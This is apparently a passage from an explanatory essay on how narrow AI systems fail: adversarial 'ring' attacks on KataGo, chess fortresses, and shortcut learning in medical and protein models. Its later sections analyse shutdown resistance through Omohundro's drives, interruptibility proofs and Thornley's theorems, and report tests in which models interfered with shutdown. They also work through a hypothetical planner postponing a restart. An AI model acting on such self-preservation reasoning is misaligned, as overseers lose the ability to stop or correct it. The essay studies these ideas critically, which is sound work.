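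Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, the final KataGo beat nearly every adversary it had trained against, but the last adversary, which it had not trained against, won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. An adversary from outside the nine rounds won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the training had made KataGo harder to beat but had not removed the weakness.

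Tseng and colleagues' other defence was to use a transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. A transformer can relate distant points directly. The team trained one to about the level of the best humans, but a ring-building adversary still beat it in 78 per cent of games. The team now suspects that training by self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against copies of itself rarely encounters large rings, because neither side has learned to attack them.

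The "gift attack" exploits another weakness in KataGo. KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier position. It had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The attack won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but it worked less well against deeper search, which can find the problem a few moves ahead.

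The online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo might have nearly the right concept of a living group, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it might have so many errors that someone could always find another. Tseng and colleagues' results fit the second possibility better. A person who understands why a ring is vulnerable can defend rings of any size, but KataGo seems to have learned about one variety at a time. This is close to what Freeborn means by fractured understanding.

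Later work has reduced the weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games from the original attack, the attack's probability of success was 70 per cent against a purely convolutional network and 24 per cent against the mixed one. But these were old games, and KataGo had also done well against old attacks. KataGo itself moved to transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. The earlier transformer's record is a reason to wait for a newly trained adversary before concluding that rings are no longer a problem.

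A match in July 2026 gives an idea of how specialised the trick is. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour. In the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting. Many experts had thought a single win would be a success, and Shin said afterwards that he could not be confident of winning consistently with two stones. Pelrine, a far weaker player, had given an earlier version of KataGo a nine-stone handicap. A program can be well ahead of everyone in ordinary play and helpless in one kind of position, so its strength in one is a poor guide to its strength in the other.

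### Fortresses in chess

A fortress is a chess position in which the weaker side draws because the stronger side can't break through. In one famous example, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against a king and four pawns. But pawns shut in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by keeping the king on light squares, where no bishop can attack it.

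Engines have often misjudged such positions. *Diversifying AI* (2023) compares Stockfish's evaluations of many variations of the Penrose position. In one, Black has a single free bishop and three extra pawns on the f-file, and Stockfish correctly evaluates the position as a draw. With a fourth pawn on the file, the position is still a draw, but Stockfish no longer evaluates it as one. The study suggests that engines may start to misjudge these positions once one side's material advantage passes some threshold.

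This is a clearer case of reliance on a correlation. Extra pieces usually win, and Stockfish's evaluation gave them weight here even though they could do nothing. Yet Stockfish has a perfect model of how the pieces move. It can generate every legal move in the fortress and follow millions of lines, all of which end with Black still far ahead in material. The game becomes a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which may be too far ahead for the search to reach. A person doesn't need to search that far, because one argument about light and dark squares covers every line.

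A network without search can sometimes judge a position better than an engine that searches. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela built a fortress against Stockfish. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and estimated that it was about seven pawns ahead. Its estimate stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves, and a three-pawn lead normally means a better than 99 per cent chance of winning. The largest network that Monroe and Chalmers trained gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 per cent and estimated a 76 per cent chance of a draw.

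In another position, Black could trap a white rook by advancing a pawn to b4, and the network gave this move a probability of 37 per cent, more than any other. When the researchers removed the white pawn that blocked the rook's retreat, the probability fell to 4.8 per cent. The network's estimate of Black's winning chances also fell, from 40 to 17 per cent, even though White now had one pawn fewer. A program that only counted material would have raised its estimate.

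Monroe and Chalmers chose these positions to illustrate their network's strengths, so we can't infer from the positions how often it succeeds. The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a simple fortress and says that Leela Chess Zero does no better than Stockfish on such positions. Networks can also give inconsistent verdicts. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested Leela on groups of questions whose answers must agree by the logic of chess, and found examples where they didn't.

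Stockfish's weakness is partly the result of what its developers chose to improve. According to a comment below the essay, they accept a change only after it passes a long series of games between versions of the engine. Fortresses are rare, so detecting them has seldom earned enough extra points to justify more complicated code. According to the release notes for Stockfish 18, released in 2026, it evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". They credit a search that corrects the evaluation using patterns it finds along the way, but they give no figures for fortresses. If the claim is right, developers have reduced the failure without giving the engine anything like the argument about coloured squares.

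### Asthma, hospitals and scanners

A medical program can fail on cases that nobody designed to trap it. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other patients.

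A neural network was the most accurate model in the project. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, it gave the higher risk to the one who died about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a standard statistical method. The researchers decided not to use it because it had probably learned the same thing about asthma, and they couldn't inspect it to find out what else it had learned.

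In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 patients, using a model that shows how much each factor raises or lowers the risk. It was about as accurate as the best methods that nobody could inspect. It also treated asthma as protective, as well as heart disease and chest pain, probably for similar reasons. Because each factor had its own visible term, physicians could find these three and correct or remove them.

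A test on old records would not reveal the problem. Suppose 5 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care, 20 per cent would die at home, and 10 per cent of other patients die with ordinary care. A model that gives asthma patients a 5 per cent risk will pass every test on past patients, because that is the rate at which they died. But if a hospital uses the prediction to send asthma patients home, four times as many will die as it expected.

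The model's prediction was based on an association in the records, but the hospital needed to know how treatment would change a patient's outcome. The error came from a gap in the records, which don't show what happens to asthma patients without intensive care. A physician with only those records could make the same mistake. Physicians avoid it because they know from other sources that asthma makes breathing harder.

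In medical images, the misleading cue may have nothing to do with the patient's body. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. A network could identify which of the two an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Small details, such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, can reveal the hospital.

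The researchers scored their networks by how often they ranked an image with pneumonia above one without it. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and Maryland scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every Maryland image would have scored 0.861 on the mixed set without examining the lungs at all. But guessing would have scored 0.5 in Indiana, so the network had also learned something that carried over to another hospital. It used both the source of an image and some signs of disease, and only the test on Indiana images separated the two effects.

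Researchers have continued to find such shortcuts. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (November 2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks did better than chance, though a knee contains no direct sign of either habit. They had apparently learned differences in equipment and in the patients each clinic served.

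General-purpose models have a related problem. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from medical test questions that were supposed to depend on them. Leading models, including GPT-5, still often chose the right answer. A good guess from the text isn't always a fault, since these models can recall a great deal of medicine, but their original scores did not measure their ability to read images.

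### Proteins with a ruined binding site

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Programs such as AlphaFold 3 take the protein's amino acid sequence and the chemical formula of a small molecule, and predict the position of every atom in both. Because these programs are accurate on known examples, people hope they have learned some of the physics that binds the molecule to the protein.

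Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, tested this by changing the pocket where the enzyme CDK2 binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. In one test they replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the parts that hold ATP in place. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The four programs they tested, AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, all still tended to put ATP in or near its usual place, and some of the predictions for the filled pocket had atoms overlapping in physically impossible ways.

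The phenylalanine version is the stronger evidence. ATP might still bind weakly to the glycine version, because it also touches the protein's backbone, which that version leaves in place. But in the phenylalanine version the predicted ATP overlaps the protein, and two atoms can't occupy the same space. A program that reliably applied even this simple constraint would have moved the ATP or changed the protein's shape.

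The programs may have relied on a shortcut. CDK2 belongs to a large family of enzymes that bind ATP in the same place, and its sequence still resembles the family's after a dozen or so changes. In nature, an enzyme with such a sequence nearly always binds ATP in that pocket, because a cell with a ruined pocket would have lost an enzyme it needs. The programs also learned from experimentally solved structures, and when one of these contains both a protein and a small molecule, the two normally did bind. As with the asthma patients, the data contained few examples of the case that mattered, which here was a protein that doesn't bind the molecule.

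The test does not show that these programs contain no physics. They usually get the distances between atoms right in ordinary proteins, and they may represent those distances well but still place the molecule by recognizing the protein's family. Researchers would have to look inside the programs to find out, as they have done with chess networks. Either way, the result is a serious warning for chemists who want to know how a mutation will affect a drug.

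### Taxi routes and detours

The network that learned to predict taxi routes in Manhattan shows how a stricter test can change the assessment of a system. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested more than whether its next turn was legal. The possible ways on from an intersection don't depend on how the taxi got there. So if two routes end at the same intersection and the taxis have the same destination, a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. This network often accepted different ones.

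When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the network's chosen turns with other legal turns in the detour test, the share of trips that reached their destination by a legal route fell from about 99 per cent to about two-thirds. On a route of 40 turns, the chance of at least one replacement is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. A single detour was therefore usually enough to make a trip of roughly that length fail.

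Vafa and colleagues reasonably inferred that the network had no coherent map, but Queloz, Beckmann and a colleague later found one, which suggests that the network had only lost track of its position. Networks trained on random wandering handled detours far better than those trained on efficient routes, probably because efficient routes seldom include recovering from a wrong turn. KataGo had much the same limitation because it trained by playing itself, and it couldn't learn how to attack rings of stones if neither side ever built them.

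### Human illusions and expert blind spots

People also fail in ways that seem absurd to anyone who knows the answer. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. A person can measure the lines, know they are equal, and still see one as longer, so a person can have a correct belief that doesn't control every process it should.

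Experts overlook things in their own field. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for small nodules that might be cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, though eye tracking showed that most of those twenty had looked directly at it. We wouldn't conclude from this that they didn't understand lungs, because they were searching for something else, and their method worked well on every scan they were likely to see.

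Chess players have a similar weakness. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong players a position with two checkmates, one following a well-known pattern and the other shorter but less familiar. Many found the familiar one and missed the shorter one. They said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the solution they already had. Players of the same strength found the shorter checkmate when the position was changed so that the familiar pattern no longer worked, so the familiar idea had kept the others from seeing a solution they were able to work out.

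These examples show that a ridiculous mistake doesn't prove a program lacks understanding of its domain, since radiologists and chess masters make such mistakes too. KataGo also faced an adversary that had played a vast number of games against a copy of it that never learned from its defeats. No person has had to face such an opponent. If somebody could keep a grandmaster from learning and try millions of traps, they would probably find a few that worked every time.

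But people recover from such failures more easily than KataGo did. The radiologists could all see the gorilla once someone pointed it out, and a Go player can learn to avoid the ring trick from a short explanation. KataGo lost the same way in game after game, and after it had practised against one version of the trick, it still lost to others. This counts more against its understanding of rings than against its understanding of ordinary fights, where no comparable weakness has been found.

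### How to tell the explanations apart

A single wrong answer doesn't show whether a system has no model of its domain, has a model with gaps, or has a model it didn't use. A researcher can learn more by varying the case, examining what the system represents when it fails, and checking which other failures a fix also corrects.

| | No model | A model with gaps | A sound model that was not used |
|---|---|---|---|
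| Where it fails | Wherever the usual cue and the truth come apart | In one region, while it copes with misleading cues elsewhere | Where another mechanism gives a stronger signal |
| When the cause changes but the cue stays | The answer stays the same | The answer changes correctly outside the gap | The internal state changes, but the answer may not |
| What the inside contains during a failure | Nothing that tracks the cause | A state that tracks it wrongly in this region | A state that tracks it correctly |
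| What repairs it | New training, often on very many cases | Examples from the missing region | Strengthening the state or weakening its rival |

Evidence from inside a system is the most informative but also the easiest to misread. Researchers who find no internal model may have looked in the wrong layer or for the wrong quantity, as happened with the first simple probes of Othello-GPT. The evidence is strongest when amplifying an internal state that was already correct restores the right answer, as it did in many of the puzzles where the solution appeared inside Leela's network but was then lost.

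Repairs are informative only if someone tests them on cases outside the new training data. After retraining, KataGo beat the old adversary but lost to the new ones, which suggests that it had not already represented what rings have in common. If training on small rings had also protected it against large ones, that would have suggested that it had and needed only a correction.

Researchers could apply the same approach to the protein programs, starting with an enzyme whose pocket is full. They could look for a state inside the program that tracks the lack of space, then strengthen it and see whether the ATP moves out. If it did, the programs would have the relevant physics but fail to apply it. If a thorough search found no such state, there would be a much stronger case that the programs place ATP mainly by recognising the enzyme's family.

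## Why it matters that a narrow system does not reason about being shut down

A program can have an excellent model of chess positions but no information about the computer it runs on or the people who can switch it off. Many arguments about the dangers of AI concern systems that have this information and might act on it. Chess was an early example in these arguments of a purpose that seems harmless.

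### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. Without that care, he argued, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains why. Suppose the robot's goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it can expect to win more by preventing people from unplugging it. Nothing in the goal counts against killing, so if one person kept trying to unplug the robot, killing that person could become part of its plan. It would also resist being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

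Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. A system can have them without fear or evolved instincts. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he allows exceptions for a few odd goals, such as turning oneself off.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of possibilities its designers gave it to search. More computing power would not change this. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead for each side multiplies the work by about 1,200. A program that ran a thousand times faster could therefore look roughly one move further for each side, or somewhat more with pruning, but it would still examine only chess positions.

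The Utrecht reply accepts that a program might find the tactics Omohundro describes if its search included actions outside chess. For example, if people taught chess to a military drone that could already identify and kill combatants, they should not be surprised when it killed its opponent. But on this view, giving the program such actions assumes what Omohundro had to show.

The two sides describe different machines. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to achieve its goal, and makes its prediction about systems powerful enough to change their own software and hardware. A robot that fits this definition can take actions outside the game from the start. Deep Blue and AlphaZero do not fit it. The Utrecht reply is right about existing chess programs, and Omohundro's conclusion is plausible for a kind of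 machine that nobody needs to build to play chess.

### What resistance to shutdown requires

Omohundro's argument depends on four features of the robot:

1. It has a self-model, meaning that its picture of the world includes the robot itself as something that runs and that people can stop.
2. Some of its actions affect whether it shuts down.
3. It has a goal that shutdown would frustrate.
4. It plans, predicting how each action would change the chance of shutdown and how shutdown would affect the goal.

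A chess engine represents the board and a few extra facts, such as whose move it is. In tournaments it also receives the time left on its clock and uses that to set its search time. The time left concerns the engine's own running, but the engine has no representation of the computer, the power supply or the operator.

The engine's only output is a move. A move could affect shutdown indirectly, for example if the operator always switched off the computer after a loss. But its search contains no branch in which an operator reacts to anything, so the engine can't choose a move to avoid being switched off. Giving it control of the power switch would make no difference unless its search could also predict what the switch does.

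Whether shutdown frustrates a chess engine's goal depends on how we describe the goal. An engine that loses power one move before checkmate does not win that game. However, it evaluates positions by estimating how the game will end under the rules, and a power cut is not one of the possible endings. According to an essay from Human Progress, no chess engine resists being switched off when it is about to deliver mate.

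Thornley (2024) argues in *The shutdown problem* that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, doesn't know that people could shut it down. It also couldn't stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want, whatever MuZero may want. Thornley is willing to describe how a system acts instead of what it knows or wants. MuZero acts as if it knows that rooks are worth more than knights, and a more general agent might act as if it knew about its off switch. We can therefore ask about shutdown without first settling whether either system understands anything.

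### The decision a planner would face

Suppose a planner with all four features has a task that is worth 1 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't. There is a probability of 0.3 that someone will shut it down first, and otherwise it is certain to finish. It can prevent the shutdown by copying itself to another computer, which takes time and costs 0.05. Its expected scores are

leave things alone: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70

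prevent shutdown: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

The planner would prevent the shutdown at any cost below 0.30. At a cost of 0.05, even a 6 per cent chance of shutdown would be enough for it to act. The calculation values the planner's own survival only as a means of finishing the task.

A chess engine on the same computer might be comparing a bishop move that wins 62 per cent of the time with a rook move that wins 58 per cent of the time. It can choose only chess moves, so it cannot act to protect the computer. If a programmer multiplied both figures by 0.7 to allow for the chance of shutdown, they would fall to about 43 and 41 per cent, and the engine would still move the bishop.

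*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves a more general result about resources. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with something else, and it is convergent if it helps with many different final goals. The paper's model divides the universe into regions. The agent gives each region a value that depends on its state, and chooses the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the total.

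In the "Bit Universe", each region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a zero into a one or the reverse. In one example, the agent's goal is to have as many ones as possible in region A, which contains two zeros, and it is indifferent to region B, which contains two ones. Using only A, it can burn one zero to change the other, which leaves a single one. Burning both digits in B gives it enough energy to change both zeros in A, so the best plan destroys B's contents even though the agent is indifferent to them.

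The theorem covers any agent of this kind. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and the region can supply more resources than exploiting it uses up, then every best plan includes exploiting it, as long as those resources make a better result possible elsewhere. An agent that cares a little about the region will still exploit it if the gain elsewhere is large enough.

The same reasoning extends to shutdown, because having more possible actions never makes an agent's best plan worse, and shutdown removes nearly all of its actions. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model can represent self-preservation only crudely, because it treats the agent as separate from the universe it acts on. They could add a rule that the agent loses its powers when certain regions of that universe enter certain states, but they consider this somewhat ad hoc.

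The theorem also assumes that the agent always finds the best plan, which no real system can do. It therefore describes what a very capable planner would have reason to do, but does not show when an actual program would start doing it. For a chess engine, the universe is a single region, the board, so it has nothing elsewhere to exploit.

### Avoiding interruption without a self-model

A much simpler system can learn to avoid interruption without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards. The paper's example is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or bring in boxes from outside, which is more important and earns a larger reward. It often rains, and if the robot is outside, somebody has to shut it down and carry it indoors. Because of these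 interruptions, going outside earns less than the designers intended, so the robot may learn to stay inside.

One of their proofs uses an example with two places. In the first, the program can earn 0.9 per step by staying, or earn 1 by moving to the second, where it can keep earning 1 per step. Each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while staying is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8.

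Now suppose an operator interrupts the program on at least half of its visits to the second place, forcing it to take an action that earns nothing. The second reward averages at most 0.5, which counts as 0.25, and all later rewards together count as at most 0.5. Moving is then worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, so a program that maximises the rewards it actually receives will stay where nobody interrupts it.

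Whether a program learns to do this depends on a detail of its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods, and both keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each place. After an action earns a reward r and leads to a new place, they move the estimate for that action towards

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best action in the new place)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action actually taken there),

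where γ, here 0.5, is the weight on later rewards.

The best action in the second place is worth 2. The action the operator forces there is worth 1, because it earns nothing now but can lead to a value of 2 a step later, which counts for half. Q-learning moves its estimate for going there towards 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 whether or not the operator interrupts. If half the visits end in an interruption, Sarsa moves its estimate towards 2 half the time and towards 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 the other half. The average is 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 it can get by staying.

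Orseau and Armstrong prove that, under certain conditions, Q-learning eventually behaves as if no interruption will ever happen again. The system must be able to reach every state from every other, and the interruptions must leave it enough freedom to keep trying every action. Sarsa doesn't have this property, but a simple change gives it this property.

The Sarsa program has no self-model. Its table has no entry for the program, the operator or the reason for the interruption. But it has actions that affect interruption and a reward that interruption reduces, so training can lead it to the behavior that Omohundro's robot reaches by planning. The four features are therefore necessary for deliberate resistance, but a program can learn to avoid interruption with only two of them.

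Avoiding shutdown and understanding a domain are also independent. AlphaZero represents a great deal about chess but does nothing to avoid shutdown. A table with four entries can lead a program to avoid its operator. Training could give even a chess network a habit of avoiding interruption. If engineers stopped every long training game and scored it as a draw, the network might learn to finish winning games sooner. This habit would be harmless because the network could express it only in chess moves.

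The interruptions in this work are temporary, and the program keeps learning afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that designers could make even an ideal learner with unlimited computing power safely interruptible, and they offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. It is a good counterexample to the claim that every such agent must resist, but it doesn't show that an agent will accept a permanent shutdown it foresees, unless its designers have built it in the right way.

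### The case for narrow services

If deliberate resistance takes four features, one way to prevent it is to build systems that lack at least one of them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people can get the benefits of very capable AI from many separate services, each with a bounded task, instead of a single general agent. Some of these services could develop new ones. He gives translation as an example of a service that might become superintelligent and remain safe. He accepts that many goals would give an agent reason to protect itself or gather resources, but denies that every goal would, or that every intelligent system pursues goals in the relevant sense.

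Drexler's proposal allows services to have broad knowledge of the world while their tasks stay narrow. He points out that such knowledge can improve translation. MYCIN could likewise have known that cholera patients die of fluid loss and still have only recommended treatment. A program could therefore have much of the outside knowledge that critics of narrow systems demand without acquiring a goal that shutdown would frustrate.

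The Human Progress essay makes a related argument, beginning with HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. The essay argues that people expect machines to behave like HAL because, until recently, every agent they knew was a product of evolution, where almost everything else depends on survival. Designers can make a machine pursue its goals only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. They might also set its reward to zero if it resists shutdown. The essay makes an exception for systems that copy themselves and compete without human control, since selection could then favour those that are hard to switch off.

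These proposals would change the planner's decision as follows. The cost of preventing shutdown is still 0.05.

| How the planner scores the outcomes | Leave things alone | Prevent shutdown | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for finishing, 0 for shutdown | 0.70 | 0.95 | Prevent |
| 1 for finishing, 1 for shutdown | 1.00 | 0.95 | Leave |
| 1 for finishing, 0 for shutdown, 0 for any resistance | 0.70 | 0 | Leave |
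| As above, but with only a 0.2 chance that the rule covers the planner's method | 0.70 | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | Prevent |

A planner that scores 1 for either completing its task or being shut down has no reason to prevent shutdown, but if it might fail at the task even when left running, getting someone to switch it off is the surer way to score 1. A penalty for resisting shutdown works if it covers every form of resistance. If the planner finds a method of resisting that the penalty probably doesn't cover, it will still prefer to use that method.

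### Thornley's theorems

Thornley examines how hard it is to close these gaps. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about agents that can interfere with the button.

In his first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. The attempt uses no resources, and the agent doesn't mind making it. Under some further conditions, such as thinking at least one step ahead and having preferences that don't form a cycle, the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the button unpressed, and reliably try to cause it if it prefers the button pressed.

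The second theorem shows why it is difficult to solve this problem by building an agent with no preference about being shut down. To be useful, an agent whose job is to discover facts should prefer finding more facts to finding fewer, at least between two runs of the same length. It could be indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three. But it must then prefer a run with four facts to a run with three, whichever run is longer. If each run can yield from zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the rest, it has a reason to influence the button.

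This result assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley explored agents with incomplete preferences, which might have no preference between a short run and a long run even if one of them is made slightly better.

The third theorem concerns how much an agent would give up to influence the shutdown button. A useful agent needs some patience, so it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. Suppose the agent will be shut down at the second step unless it spends the first step postponing shutdown. If it leaves the button alone, it finds 50 facts and is then shut down. If it postpones shutdown, it finds nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second. Under Thornley's conditions, the agent would give up the 50 facts to stay on. More patience makes an agent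 more useful for long tasks, but also willing to give up more to influence the button.

Designers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts that they could be confident in the result. An agent might hide behaviour that would make people press the button, persuade them not to press it, set up a decoy, or make copies of itself that don't respond to it. Training against each method might teach the agent to avoid only those methods, much as KataGo learned to handle one kind of ring and then lost to another. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent when it has an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

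The theorems do not apply to a chess engine, which has no way to prevent or cause a shutdown. They cast serious doubt on the suggestion that a clause against resisting shutdown would make a general agent safe. They are less of a problem for Drexler, who thinks people don't need such agents. Thornley replies in effect that leading AI companies are already trying to build agents that understand the wider world and pursue goals in it. Drexler could still be right that narrow services would be wiser, even if companies choose otherwise.

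### How much the theorems show

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that arguments about power-seeking often move too quickly from what would help an agent to what it would do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents would be likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

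His main target among the formal results is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room contains several states the agent can move between, while shutdown is a single state it can never leave. If the agent values shutdown at 3 and nothing in the rooms at more than 2, it will shut down. But if we swap the values of shutdown and one of the states in a room, the agent will enter that room. Because the rooms contain more states than shutdown does, most ways of swapping the values favour staying on. In this sense, the theorem shows that "most" goals favour avoiding shutdown.

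Thorstad objects that we learn little about a trained agent by counting exchanges, since training does not assign values to states at random. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make agents safe, or a sophisticated agent would recognise that the states are much alike and treat Dreamland as it would treat shutdown. In the second case, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

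This is a strong objection to arguments that count possible goals. It doesn't affect Thornley's theorems, which start from an agent's actual preferences. But Thorstad's point about competing goals applies to the planner in the worked example, which scores plans only on its task. If it also counted disobeying its operators as a loss of 0.30, preventing shutdown would score 1 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.65. Not preventing it would score 0.70, so the planner would choose that instead.

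Thornley's worry about weak aversions returns if the stakes rise. When finishing the task is worth 2 instead of 1, leaving things alone scores 1.40 and preventing shutdown scores 1.65. The disagreement is therefore partly about how strong and general an agent's other concerns will be, which no theorem can settle. Even if the planner resists, avoiding one shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, as Thorstad emphasises.

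In tests, some general-purpose models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The Human Progress essay describes this as role-play, in which a model continues a story about a threatened machine as its training data suggest. That may be right, but the essay also acknowledges that role-play can work just like deception, and argues that this is reason enough to keep today's agents away from people's email and bank accounts. Whatever the explanation, a chess engine cannot do the same, because it has no stories to continue and no way to act on them.

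### Harm that needs no self-model

A narrow system can be easy to switch off and still do a lot of damage if nobody notices its flaws. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective would not have resisted being turned off, but its scores on old records gave hospitals no reason to do so. KataGo's ordinary games likewise did not reveal its weakness with rings of stones.

People may also be unwilling to turn a narrow system off. If a hospital used a program to assess patients and had dismissed the staff who used to do it, switching the program off might leave nobody to do the work. The hospital's dependence on the program would then be the obstacle, whether or not the program had a model of itself.

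Misuse requires even less of the program. A program that can predict which molecules will block an enzyme can be used to look for a poison as well as a drug. Drexler warns that the AI services he proposes could empower bad actors.

Errors and misuse call for different precautions from resistance to shutdown. Testing a program on patients from another hospital can expose a shortcut, but it would not stop a poisoner. Controlling who can use a program limits misuse but does not correct its errors. Neither precaution addresses an agent with a reason to keep running. Even if an off switch works perfectly, people still need to know when to use it.

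### A general planner with a narrow tool

Benson-Tilsen and Soares end by contrasting agents that maximise a goal with tools whose autonomy and domain are too limited for dangerous subgoals to be a concern. A chess engine is such a tool when a person uses it to analyse a game. If a general planner uses the engine instead, dangerous subgoals become a concern again.

Suppose a company asks a general planner to win an online chess tournament. The planner can read messages, change settings on its computer and send positions to a chess engine. During the last round, it finds a notice that the computer will restart in ten minutes, which would forfeit the game. It gets the next move from the engine and then postpones the restart. The engine supplies only the move. The planner combines the facts that it depends on the computer, that the restart would interfere with its goal, and that it can affect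 the restart.

The restart might be routine, and the company might want it postponed. But if an operator had scheduled it because the planner was behaving badly, the same reasoning would lead the planner to resist human control. A stronger chess engine would not make the planner better at postponing restarts, but it could give the planner more reason to postpone them, because the planner has more to lose from a restart when it is more likely to win. If the tool found security flaws instead of chess moves, it could also give the planner new ways to prevent a shutdown.

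Whether a narrow system is safe depends on which system we mean, as does whether it understands chess. Drexler acknowledges that narrow services could help people develop dangerous general agents, and that the conditions under which combined services avoid behaving like agents need further study. An inspector who examined only the chess engine in the tournament would correctly find that it has no self-model and no action that affects shutdown, but would have to examine the planner to find out why the computer didn't restart.
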